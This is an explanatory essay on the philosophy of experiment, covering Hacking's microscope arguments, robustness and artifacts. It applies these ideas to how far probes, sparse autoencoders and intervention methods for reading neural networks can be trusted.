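# When scientific instruments can be trusted: Hacking, Franklin and Galison, and what their arguments imply for reading neural networks

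## What does it mean to trust an instrument, and what instruments are used on neural networks?

The philosophy of experiment is the branch of the philosophy of science that studies how people use apparatus to learn about the world. Much of it goes back to a 1981 paper in which the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking asked, "Do we see through a microscope?" This is partly a question about the word "see", but Allan Franklin (1993), in *Experimental Questions*, took the real question to be how anyone comes to believe a result produced by a complex apparatus, and how to tell a valid result from an artifact. An artifact is a pattern that comes from the instrument, the sample preparation or the analysis rather than from the thing under study. A warrant is a reason that entitles someone to believe what an instrument shows, and philosophers of experiment have spent much of their time collecting warrants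 and asking how strong each one is.

The question of when to trust an instrument now also arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems. These networks learn their abilities from data, and the people who build them mostly do not know how the finished network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out, using tools that turn a network's internal numbers into something a person can read. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies ideas about mechanism and representation to this work. The comparison with microscopes and particle detectors is this report's own.

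### Valid results and artifacts

In 1800 Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of the study of tissues, banned microscopes from his laboratory. Hacking thinks the ban was perfectly sensible (*Microscopes*, 1983). The lenses of the day focused light from the edge and the centre of the glass at different points, and red light at a different point from blue, so a speck in the specimen became a coloured smear. As late as the 1860s microscopists were seriously debating whether the globules they saw, which were artifacts, belonged to living matter.

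Preparing a specimen also creates artifacts, so better lenses did not eliminate them. Most living material is transparent, and one has to stain it to see anything in it under an ordinary microscope. Most aniline dyes are poisonous, so the observer is usually looking at a dead cell, and quite possibly at damage. Other artifacts do little harm once people know about them. Users of the interference microscope, for example, learn from practice to disregard the illusory fringes it adds. People can disagree about exactly what counts as an artifact. The anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen looked for a standard definition in the philosophy of science and found none, according to WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result*.

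A valid result need not resemble anything the eye could have seen. In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe explained that a microscope forms its image by diffraction, recombining rays that the specimen has bent, which is unlike ordinary vision. Later microscopes use polarised light, electrons or sound. Hacking concluded that we see *with* a microscope, not through it. The image is a map of the interactions between the specimen and the radiation that falls on it, and the map is good if, artifacts aside, it preserves the relations among the parts of the specimen.

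This question is narrower than the dispute over whether science describes an unobservable reality. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that the moons of Jupiter are observable, because someone could travel there and look, but that a blood platelet is not, because nobody can shrink to its size. Hacking's question arises whichever side of that dispute is right. The micrograph certainly has dots on it, and the microscopist wants to know whether the apparatus produced them. Hacking based his answer mainly on whether physically different microscopes agree and whether microscopists can successfully manipulate the specimen.

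### Why philosophers came late to experiment

For most of the twentieth century, philosophers of science paid this problem little attention. The logical positivists, who dominated the field before and after the Second World War, wanted theories to rest on observation, and they treated testing as a comparison between sentences. *Theory and Observation in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) notes that one of Carl Hempel's examples of what an observation sentence reports was an instrument's pointer coinciding with a mark on a dial. A logician can check whether a theory implies such a sentence, but that check does not cover how the pointer came to be at the mark or whether it should be there.

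The positivists' critics, chiefly Norwood Hanson, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, replied that observation is theory-laden, meaning that it depends on what the observer already believes or assumes. In a mild sense, this is true of every measurement. A thermometer reading is evidence about a patient's fever only if thermometers of that kind, used in that way, do indicate body temperature, and this holds whether or not the nurse thinks about it. In a more worrying sense, expectation shapes what people see. In 1875 Arthur Worthington began drawing the splashes of falling drops, viewed by flashes of light, and drew them as neat and symmetrical. When he turned to photography in 1894, the splashes came out irregular. He went back to his old drawings and found that he had recorded some lopsided splashes but dismissed them as accidents.

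Theory-ladenness undermines trust in instruments less than it may seem to. Joseph Priestley thought that the change of water level in a certain test of gases measured phlogiston, a supposed substance of combustion, and Antoine Lavoisier came to think that it measured oxygen, but they reported the same water levels. Hacking points out that people similarly went on believing much of what microscopes had shown them after Abbe overturned the accepted account of how a microscope works. But Franklin observes that an instrument may produce incorrect results consistently, so stability of this kind does not establish validity, and we still have to explain what makes a stable reading correct.

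Neither the positivists nor their critics took that up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), both sides cared only about the final observation statement and saw nothing of interest in the process that produces it. The historian Peter Galison adds in *Philosophy in the Laboratory* (1988) that both sides wanted a single foundation. The positivists chose observation, which they thought stayed fixed as theories changed, while their critics chose theory and held that observation changed with it. Franklin illustrates the result with Kuhn's history of early quantum theory, which scarcely mentions the measurements of heat radiation that contradicted existing theory and prompted Max Planck's work.

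The change came in the 1980s. Half of Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983) was about experiment. In *The Neglect of Experiment* (1986), Franklin, who had trained as a physicist, set out strategies that scientists use to defend a result, including when they have only one kind of apparatus. Galison's *How Experiments End* (1987) reconstructed how physicists, some of them in large teams, decided that they had found something and could stop. Galison described theory, experiment and instruments as partly independent traditions, rather than resting science on a single foundation. These traditions do not all change abruptly at the same time, so when one does, the others can provide continuity.

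*Were experiments ever neglected?* (Simons and Vagelli, 2021) shows that others had written about experiment before Hacking, Franklin and Galison, who liked to say that nobody had. Ernst Mach, Pierre Duhem and Gaston Bachelard all wrote on it, and in 1928 Hugo Dingler published a whole book on it, which he also presented as a pioneering study. Hacking's position still seems new in one respect. He insisted that experiment has a life of its own, and that it can give us reason to believe something without first relying on a theory. This matters for neural networks, where there are many instruments and rather little settled theory.

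### Three tools for reading a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A language model turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers and passes the list through many layers, each of which multiplies and adds using parameters, which are numbers fixed by training. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with every input. At one layer, for one word, there may be thousands of activations, and the whole list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Anyone who can run the network can copy these numbers out, but a single activation seldom has one clear meaning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), explains that individual units tend to respond to several unrelated things.

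One way forward is to pick a property and look for it. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a chosen property from activations. Suppose the property is that a text is about France. A researcher collects texts, labels each one yes or no, runs the network on them and records the activations a₁ to aₙ. A linear probe then computes a weighted sum:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The probe outputs yes if s is above zero and no otherwise. A fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the outputs match the labels as often as possible, and the researcher checks the result on texts not used in the fitting. For example, with three activations, weights (1, −1, 0) and b = −0.5, the activations (2, 1, 5) give s = 0.5, so the probe outputs yes, and (1, 1, 9) give s = −0.5, so it outputs no. The third activation has weight zero, so its size makes no difference. The weights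 define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a point lies along it.

A probe can find only what someone thought to ask about. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from the other end. It is a second network that rewrites each activation list x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dⱼ is a direction, fixed once the SAE has finished training. Each zⱼ is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of that direction on the present input. (Many versions add a constant term.) The part of the SAE that computes the z's from x is the encoder, and the part that adds the directions up again is the decoder. Training adjusts both so as to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many activations:

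‖x − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the directions in use and is weighted by λ.

Suppose a network has just two activations, x = (3, 4.1), and the SAE's dictionary has three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Let λ be 0.1. The SAE could reproduce x exactly with z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 4.1, which gives an error of 0 and a penalty of 0.71. Or it could use d₃ alone with z₃ = 5, which gives (3, 4). The error is then 0.01, but the penalty is only 0.5, so the total is 0.51 instead of 0.71. Training therefore favours the slightly inexact description with one direction over the exact description with two.

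Real dictionaries are far larger; Sharkey and colleagues cite one with 16 million entries for OpenAI's GPT-4. Dictionaries usually hold more directions than the activations have dimensions, because many researchers suspect that networks represent more properties than they have dimensions (the superposition hypothesis).

A latent is one unit of an SAE's dictionary. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers commonly look at the texts on which its value is highest and then give it a name, such as "French cities". Much of the literature calls the latent a feature of the network. Williams and colleagues object that "feature" then stands both for something inside the model and for a property of the input. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that carries it, and its content. This report also reserves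 "feature" for a property that the network itself is supposed to represent. A latent is part of the tool, and whether it corresponds to a feature has to be tested.

Probes and SAEs only read activations. To find out what the activations do, researchers change them while the network is running. Consider a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". In ablation, researchers remove a component, typically by setting its activations to zero, and see whether "Paris" becomes less likely. In patching, they first run the model on "The capital of Italy is", save the value of some component, and then substitute it for that component's value during the sentence about France. If the answer moves towards "Rome", the component matters to the difference between the two sentences. Patching may not reveal what the sentences have in common. As Sharkey and colleagues note of this example, it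 does not locate whatever determines that the answer should be a city. In steering, researchers add a multiple of some direction to the activations and watch what the model writes. The direction might be the average difference between activations on texts about Italy and on texts about France.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular computation. Researchers start by choosing a task, such as naming capitals, and representing the network as a diagram of parts connected by arrows. They then patch or ablate the parts, keep those that affect the task, propose a role for each and test the proposals. In the circuit for the sentence about France, some components might carry information about the country from the word "France" to the end of the sentence, and others might use it to produce the capital. Researchers usually check whether a circuit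 is faithful, meaning that it behaves like the whole network on the task, minimal, meaning that it contains nothing unnecessary, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that matters.

The parts of a circuit can also be entries in a learned dictionary. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from researchers at Anthropic, finds such circuits using a replacement model, which swaps certain layers of the original for a more readable component trained to imitate them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, traces a route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" in this route, the model answered "Sacramento".

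### Present, used, or the network's own

Results from these tools can support three claims, and people easily treat support for one as support for the next. The weakest is that some information is present in the activations, meaning it can be recovered from them. A stronger claim is that the network uses the information, so changing the information would change the output. The strongest is that the tool divides the activations into the network's own units of computation.

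A person or a model can carry information that plays no part in a given task. A listener may be able to tell from a woman's accent where she grew up, though her accent doesn't affect how she does her taxes. Similarly, while a model is processing the French sentence, a probe might recover from its activations that the country's name has six letters, though the model might never use that fact to produce "Paris". Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. They would use probes only to suggest hypotheses, which interventions then have to confirm.

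Steering a network successfully with a direction also doesn't show that the network treats that direction as a unit. In the small dictionary above, adding 5 times d₃ to the activations is the same operation as adding 3 times d₁ and 4 times d₂, because both add (3, 4). If a researcher steers with d₃ and the output changes as predicted, the experiment shows that adding this vector affects the output. It can't show whether the network treats d₃ as one thing or handles d₁ and d₂ separately, since the network receives the same numbers either way. Evidence that d₃ is a unit has to come from elsewhere, for instance from how later layers respond when d₁ and d₂ each vary alone.

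The strongest claim may also have no single right answer. Williams and colleagues doubt that every network has one true decomposition. A biologist may describe the same animal as organs, cells or molecules, and each description can identify a real mechanism. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control for the purpose at hand, and more than one may do this well. A researcher who accepts this can still be wrong about whether information is present or whether the network uses it. But she can no longer assume that when two dictionaries divide the same activations differently, at least one of them must be mistaken.

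## Why would agreement between different microscopes show that something is there?

Hacking's main example comes from his first experience of laboratory work. Under a low-powered electron microscope, blood platelets (the cell fragments that help blood to clot) show small dark dots. Biologists call these dense bodies, meaning only that they are dense to electrons. The dots move and change as a cell develops or falls ill, so people guessed that they might be important in the biology of blood. But they might have been artifacts of the electron microscope, and Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were.

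The experimenters tested the dots by looking for them with a different physical process. A weak electron microscope has about the same power as a good light microscope, so both can show structures of the same size. The experimenters fixed slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid whose squares were marked with capital letters, and photographed them with the electron microscope. They then took the slices with the most striking arrangements of dots, stained them with a fluorescent dye, and photographed them again under a fluorescence microscope, which forms its image from light that the specimen re-emits. Using the letters, they could compare the same part of the same slice in both photographs. The dots were in the same places, and Skaer changed his mind after about five minutes with the finished pictures.

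Electron transmission and fluorescent re-emission have almost nothing in common physically. If the dots were artifacts, two unrelated processes would have had to produce the same false dots in the same places repeatedly, which Hacking called "a preposterous coincidence". This argument gets much of its strength from the detail of the pattern. Suppose that each instrument scattered five spurious dots at random among a hundred possible positions. Both pictures would always contain dots, but the two arrangements would match only about once in 75 million trials.

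The argument resembles a well-known defence of scientific realism, that it would be a cosmic accident if a false theory predicted so many things correctly. Hacking insisted that his argument was more modest, because there was no theory of dense bodies to defend.

Agreement between microscopes also does not show what the dots are. In March 1947 *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph on its cover as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist G. S. Stent later said that the caption made no sense, given how little anyone then understood about genes. Hacking treated agreement as one of several grounds for belief, along with biochemistry and success in manipulating the specimen, and he did not think it conclusive. Similarly, a driver who sees dark patches in the same place on a hot road from several angles is usually right to conclude that they are puddles and not a mirage.

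### The grid

Hacking also argued from the lettered grid. Someone draws a large grid in pen and ink, with a letter in each square. A manufacturer shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal on the result to make a disc. The disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but almost any kind of microscope shows the original letters. Hacking wrote that anyone who doubted the letters were there would have to believe that a demon had arranged for a dozen unrelated physical processes to give the same false picture.

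Nobody knew beforehand what was in a platelet, so the two micrographs could only be compared with each other. With the grid, we know what is there because we made it. Suppose that every microscope closed up narrow gaps, so that a C looked like an O. The microscopes would all agree, but we could find the error by comparing any of their images with the drawing. This is a simple case of calibration, and it can catch an error that all the instruments share. However, a sharp-edged piece of metal is an easy specimen. A microscope that shows the letters correctly may still give a misleading image of soft, transparent tissue that had to be sliced and stained.

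### The argument in probabilities

Suppose that before looking we give the dots a probability of 0.2 of being real. Suppose also that an instrument shows the pattern with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not. These numbers are only illustrative. If one instrument shows the pattern, Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

If two independent instruments show it, the result is

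(0.2 × 0.9²) / (0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1²) = 0.162 / 0.170 ≈ 0.95

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The pattern is nine times as probable if the dots are real as if they are not, and this factor of nine is the likelihood ratio. The odds that the dots are real start at 1 to 4. Seeing the pattern with one instrument multiplies the odds by nine, which gives 9 to 4, and seeing it with an independent second instrument multiplies them by nine again, which gives 81 to 4.

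Now suppose the second picture is a photocopy of the first. If the first picture shows the dots, the photocopy will too, whether or not they are real. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and belief stays at 0.69. The second instrument in the earlier calculation was no more accurate than this photocopy, but it added support because its errors were independent of the first instrument's.

The philosopher William Wimsatt generalized this reasoning in a 1981 paper on robustness. A result is robust when several independent methods reach it. If n methods each go wrong with probability p, independently of one another, the probability that they all go wrong is pⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. Wimsatt thought that the many scientific uses of robustness all aim to distinguish the real from the illusory, and that they all require "at least partial independence". Scientists do reason this way. *Characterizing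 the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012) describes reviewers who hold up a paper until its authors have reached the result by another method.

### Van Fraassen's objections

Van Fraassen, who does not count a platelet as observable, answered Hacking in 1985 in *Empiricism in the Philosophy of Science*. He suggested that the images may match because people use one microscope as the standard for adjusting another, and go on adjusting until they match. The worry is realistic. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, cites the philosopher William Bechtel's finding that scientists often calibrate new techniques against existing ones. But such adjustment most easily explains agreement on the specimens used to make it. It is harder to see how it could make dots appear in the same unforeseen places in a new slice of platelet, especially when the person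 comparing the images expected the dots to be artifacts.

Van Fraassen's other explanation of the match is that the same thing goes into two instruments with similar mechanisms, so similar images come out. This doesn't require the images to resemble the thing. Hacking would deny that the mechanisms are similar, but even if they are, anyone who accepts this explanation concedes a good deal to him. If a common input explains the match, then something in the specimen is responsible for the dots, which is what Skaer wanted to know. The remaining dispute is about how faithfully the image depicts it.

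In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), van Fraassen later proposed that we regard microscopes as engines that create new things for us to see, rather than as windows onto a hidden world. He compared their images to rainbows, which he called public hallucinations. Anyone can photograph a rainbow, and its angle is always 42 degrees, but two observers see it in different places and there is no coloured arch in the sky. He agreed that a microscope's image, unlike a rainbow, can consistently be taken as a picture of a real object, but he denied that it *must* be. When we see a tree reflected in a lake, we can also look at the tree and check how the tree, the reflection and our own position are related. With a microscope, we postulate those relations and cannot check them in the same way.

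Hacking would reply that agreement between unrelated instruments is itself a check. Whether he is right depends on how special one takes the unaided eye to be. According to *Experience generalized*, the eye was never special, because experience gets its authority from the physical continuity between the thing and the observer, which an instrument can also provide. Someone who sides with van Fraassen can still use Skaer's test, though. They would take it to show a regularity among images and expect the dots to appear under further instruments, while remaining agnostic about what causes the dots. They could still agree with Hacking about which micrographs to discard.

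Van Fraassen also noticed that the grid argument is circular. Hacking says he knows the disc carries a grid because the manufacturing process is reliable, and that he knows the process is reliable because we can check the discs with a microscope. Still, the check could have shown that the process was unreliable. An error would escape the check only if the shrinking spoiled the letters and each of a dozen kinds of microscope restored them, which would be another preposterous coincidence. The grid therefore won't persuade anyone who rejected the argument from coincidence in the case of the platelets. It is useful to those who accept the argument and want to know whether their instruments share a fault.

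### What makes two instruments different?

Hacking held that people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one. They had kept trusting microscopes after Abbe's theory changed their understanding of how the instruments worked. They also kept trusting them later, after learning that a field emission microscope's images of ring-shaped molecules came from diffraction and were not shadows formed by absorption, as they had thought.

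However, the argument from coincidence requires more than trust in an image, because someone has to use physics to judge that the two instruments work by unrelated processes. If people can be so wrong about how one instrument works, they could also believe that two instruments work differently when both share a process, and perhaps a fault. Hacking's best defence is that this judgement relies on theory about light and electrons, which physicists understand well, and not on any view about cells. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, add that two methods may safely share a well-established theory. Shared assumptions are a problem when they have a real chance of being false.

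Stegenga and Menon also show that two methods can be physically different without giving independent results in the sense the calculation requires. The calculation multiplies the likelihood ratios because it assumes that the two results are independent of each other, both if the dots are real and if they are not. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective whose suspects are half from La Jolla and half from elsewhere. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others for each trait, so either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. They admit that the case is contrived and do not suggest that such cases are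 common, but it shows that using different equipment for two tests is not enough to establish that their results are independent.

A more ordinary failure occurs when different instruments depend on the same earlier step. Stegenga and Menon call the result pseudorobustness, a term they trace to Wimsatt. One of their examples is the evidence Oswald Avery and his colleagues published in 1944 that DNA is the substance that can transform one type of bacterium into another. Six kinds of test agreed, including chemical analysis, ultraviolet absorption and the effects of enzymes. But all six used the same purified extract, and critics objected that it might contain up to 5% protein that nobody could detect. Avery's conclusion was correct, but the six tests supported it less than six independent tests would have.

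Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that half of each instrument's false alarms come from a shared preparation step, which affects both instruments at once, and that the other sources are independent. Each instrument still has a false alarm rate of 0.1, but the chance that both show the pattern when it is not real is now about 0.053 instead of 0.01. Agreement therefore raises belief to only 0.79 instead of 0.95. Adding more instruments that use the same preparation helps little, because the chance of a unanimous false alarm cannot fall below 0.05, and belief cannot rise above 0.82.

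### The mesosome

The best-known case of false agreement is the mesosome, a bag of membrane that microbiologists thought they had found inside bacteria. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James argued that it was real, partly because it appeared under both light and electron microscopes and after the cells had been fixed (chemically preserved) in several ways. By the mid-1980s microbiologists had decided that it was an artifact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, experiments had shown that the fixatives damage membranes and so produce the mesosomes.

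Philosophers disagree about what the mesosome case shows about robustness. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that it counts against robustness because, as Culp relates in *Defending Robustness* (1994), electron microscopists had for 15 years taken micrographs from a variety of preparations as evidence that mesosomes exist. Culp replied that in the end the more robust body of data was evidence against mesosomes. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody has a way of measuring which of two conflicting bodies of data is more robust. Robert Hudson thinks robustness played no part in the microbiologists' judgment. On his account, they trusted a method of preparation while they had reason to think it reliable, and stopped when they learned what it did to membranes.

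Culp's and Hudson's accounts seem hard to tell apart in the experiments themselves. If the mesosomes disappear when the preparation changes, the result is not robust, and the experimenter has also learned that the preparation was producing them.

### When instruments disagree

Stegenga's main complaint is that agreement of the kind Hacking describes is rare. Different methods usually give conflicting results, or results so unlike each other that it is unclear whether they conflict. His example is the spread of influenza, as the evidence stood in 2009. Clinicians thought the virus spread only by close contact, because outbreaks did not spread far and hospital staff seldom caught it unless they cared closely for a patient. Some virologists thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models, animal experiments and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. Stegenga concludes that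 robustness is "worse than useless" in such cases, because having several methods created the problem.

The illustrative numbers make his point clearer. If one instrument shows the dots and an equally good, independent one does not, the likelihood ratios of 9 and 1/9 cancel, and belief returns to 0.2. But if the second instrument could not have shown the dots anyway, its failure to show them is not evidence against them, and belief stays at 0.69. Dense bodies do not appear under every technique, and Hacking wasn't troubled by this. Whether he should have been depends on what each technique can detect, which can't be learned by counting the instruments for and against.

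*Robust and Discordant Evidence*, a reply to Stegenga that draws on clinical research, defends robustness as an aim of inquiry. This seems reasonable, since a conflict between methods can prompt researchers to find out which one is at fault, though it doesn't settle what they should believe in the meantime.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks philosophers have been looking for the wrong kind of difference between methods. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* jiggling in water. He first supposed that the motion was peculiar to that pollen, but other pollens moved too. Perhaps it came from a vital force in living matter, so Brown tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting.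 The physicist Jean Perrin concluded that the motion came from the fluid, in line with Albert Einstein's molecular explanation of 1905.

Many of these experiments differed in only one respect, so they did not rely on unrelated chunks of physics. Their results were not probabilistically independent, since a vital force that moves one kind of pollen would probably move the next kind too. The series was persuasive because each change ruled out a rival explanation that the earlier experiments had not. According to Schupbach, a new method adds useful diversity when the favoured hypothesis would explain why the method detected the result, while some remaining rival would explain why it failed to.

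This also shows that the calculation above was simplified. "The dots are not real" covers several hypotheses, and the false alarm rate of 0.1 is an average over them. Once the first instrument has shown the dots, the hypotheses on which it would show them become more probable, so a second instrument with the same weakness is more likely to give a false alarm too. Stegenga and Menon still maintain that full independence, where it holds, guarantees some gain in support. But they agree with Schupbach that this guarantee falls well short of the special force that people often claim for robustness.

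Suppose the first electron micrograph of the platelets leaves three explanations for the dots: they are real (probability 0.2), the electron microscope produced them (0.4), or the slicing and mounting produced them (0.4). A fluorescence microscope would probably show the dots if they were real (say 0.9) and probably not if the electron microscope had produced them (0.1). But it images the same slice, so it would also probably show dots produced by the slicing and mounting (0.9). Seeing the dots with the fluorescence microscope therefore lowers the probability that the electron microscope produced them from 0.4 to 0.07, but raises the probability that they are real only to 0.31. The probability that the slicing and mounting produced them rises to 0.62.

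Hacking was right to claim only that the dense bodies are not an artifact of the electron microscope. On these numbers, even if a dozen more microscopes showed the dense bodies in the same slice, it would still be twice as probable that slicing had produced them as that they were real. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to look for the dense bodies in an uncut platelet.

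## Do methods for reading neural networks agree independently of one another?

The argument from coincidence works only if the instruments are unlikely to make the same mistake. An interpretability researcher can run one method twice, run different methods on the same network, or run a method on different networks. Each option leaves the two runs with less in common than the one before, so agreement between their results should be stronger evidence.

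### The same method run twice

An SAE's dictionary starts as random numbers, which are determined by a setting called the seed. If the finished dictionary listed the network's own units, the seed should make no difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the seed.

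The entries of a dictionary come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to work out which latent in one SAE corresponded to which in the other. They measured the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. An algorithm then paired the latents to maximize the average similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this threshold, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees, is stricter than it sounds.

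For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the latent paired with it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably have missed it.

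Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, were more optimistic, and reported a consistency of 0.80 on the same Pythia model. This figure is the average similarity over all pairs, not the share of latents that matched, so a pair with a similarity of 0.5, which Paulo and Belrose would have counted as a failure, still adds to the score. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to, but they do disagree about which design is more stable. Song and colleagues favour TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input and set the rest to zero, while Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty more stable. The ranking may depend on which latents are averaged, since Song and colleagues' penalty-trained SAE had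 many rarely active latents, which lowered its score. In their TopK SAE, too, the average similarity between runs was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common.

Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries without either being wrong. Song and colleagues made artificial data from 80 known directions and trained SAEs with 160 latents on it. Each dictionary matched the true directions with a score of 0.95, but the dictionaries matched each other with a score of only 0.77, because each run used its spare latents differently.

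In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the latents that fail to reappear by training 96 TopK SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-2 with different seeds. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one.

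The unstable latents did not recur individually, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. Similarly, one surveyor might record positions in a field by distance north and east, and another by distance northeast and southeast. They share no direction, but both can describe every point. To show that this can happen to SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 of 100 true directions lay in a single plane. Different runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

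Agreement about a region is also weaker evidence than agreement about a direction. The unstable latents' region had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space's dimension, by the researchers' measure, and two regions that large would overlap substantially by chance. Hacking's platelet example was persuasive because the dots matched in detail, and agreement about a region lacks much of that detail.

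More training data makes SAEs agree more, but only up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). On Google's Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched the reference's. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that SAE dictionaries converge as the data grow, provided there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. More data cannot make the best dictionary unique. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion tokens.

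Training an SAE again with a different random seed is like photographing the same slice of platelet again with the same microscope. If a latent reappears, the random start did not produce it, but the training method or the texts might have. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) add that a latent's recurrence does not show that its label is correct.

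### Different methods on one network

Probes, SAEs and interventions often seem to disagree, but it can be hard to tell whether they really do. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that accurately read a property from activations, even though steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Both results can be right, because a network need not use all the information in its activations.

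Other comparisons measure which method performs better. Lamsiyah and colleagues tested steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. Directions taken from average differences between raw activations scored 84.5, and directions taken from average differences between SAE latents scored 42.3. The better settings for the two methods were at different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. Even if it did, a difference in steering performance wouldn't show whether the two methods had found the same thing.

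Methods can agree and still all be wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. A small invented case illustrates it. Suppose a network has two activations, u and v. On texts about France u is 1, and on texts about Italy it is −1, but no later layer uses u. Later layers would answer "Paris" if v were 1, but v is 0 on every ordinary text, and the network normally finds the capital another way. A probe that computes u + v distinguishes the two countries perfectly. A researcher then patches along the same diagonal direction, replacing the Italian activations' component in that direction with the French one. This turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), and the network answers "Paris". The probe and the patch agree on a direction that the network never used before the experiment.

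A newer tool allows a closer comparison. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns the activations at one layer into a ranked list of words. A small change to these activations, h, changes the final layer roughly in proportion, both at the current word and at later ones, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes the proportions. The researchers averaged this matrix over many positions in a thousand texts to get one matrix J for each layer. They then multiplied h by J and applied the network's own last step, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations generally make the model more likely to say, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting,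 the list showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones.

The J-lens gives a direction for each word. The researchers compared these directions with ones they had found in a more usual way, by averaging activations on a request to talk about a concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. A combination of 16 J-lens directions typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of a direction found by averaging. The researchers then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped one item's direction for another's. The new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the part that the J-lens accounted for, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same strength. The methods therefore overlapped in the part that affects what the model reports. This overlap is less surprising given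 that the researchers had defined J-lens directions by their effect on words.

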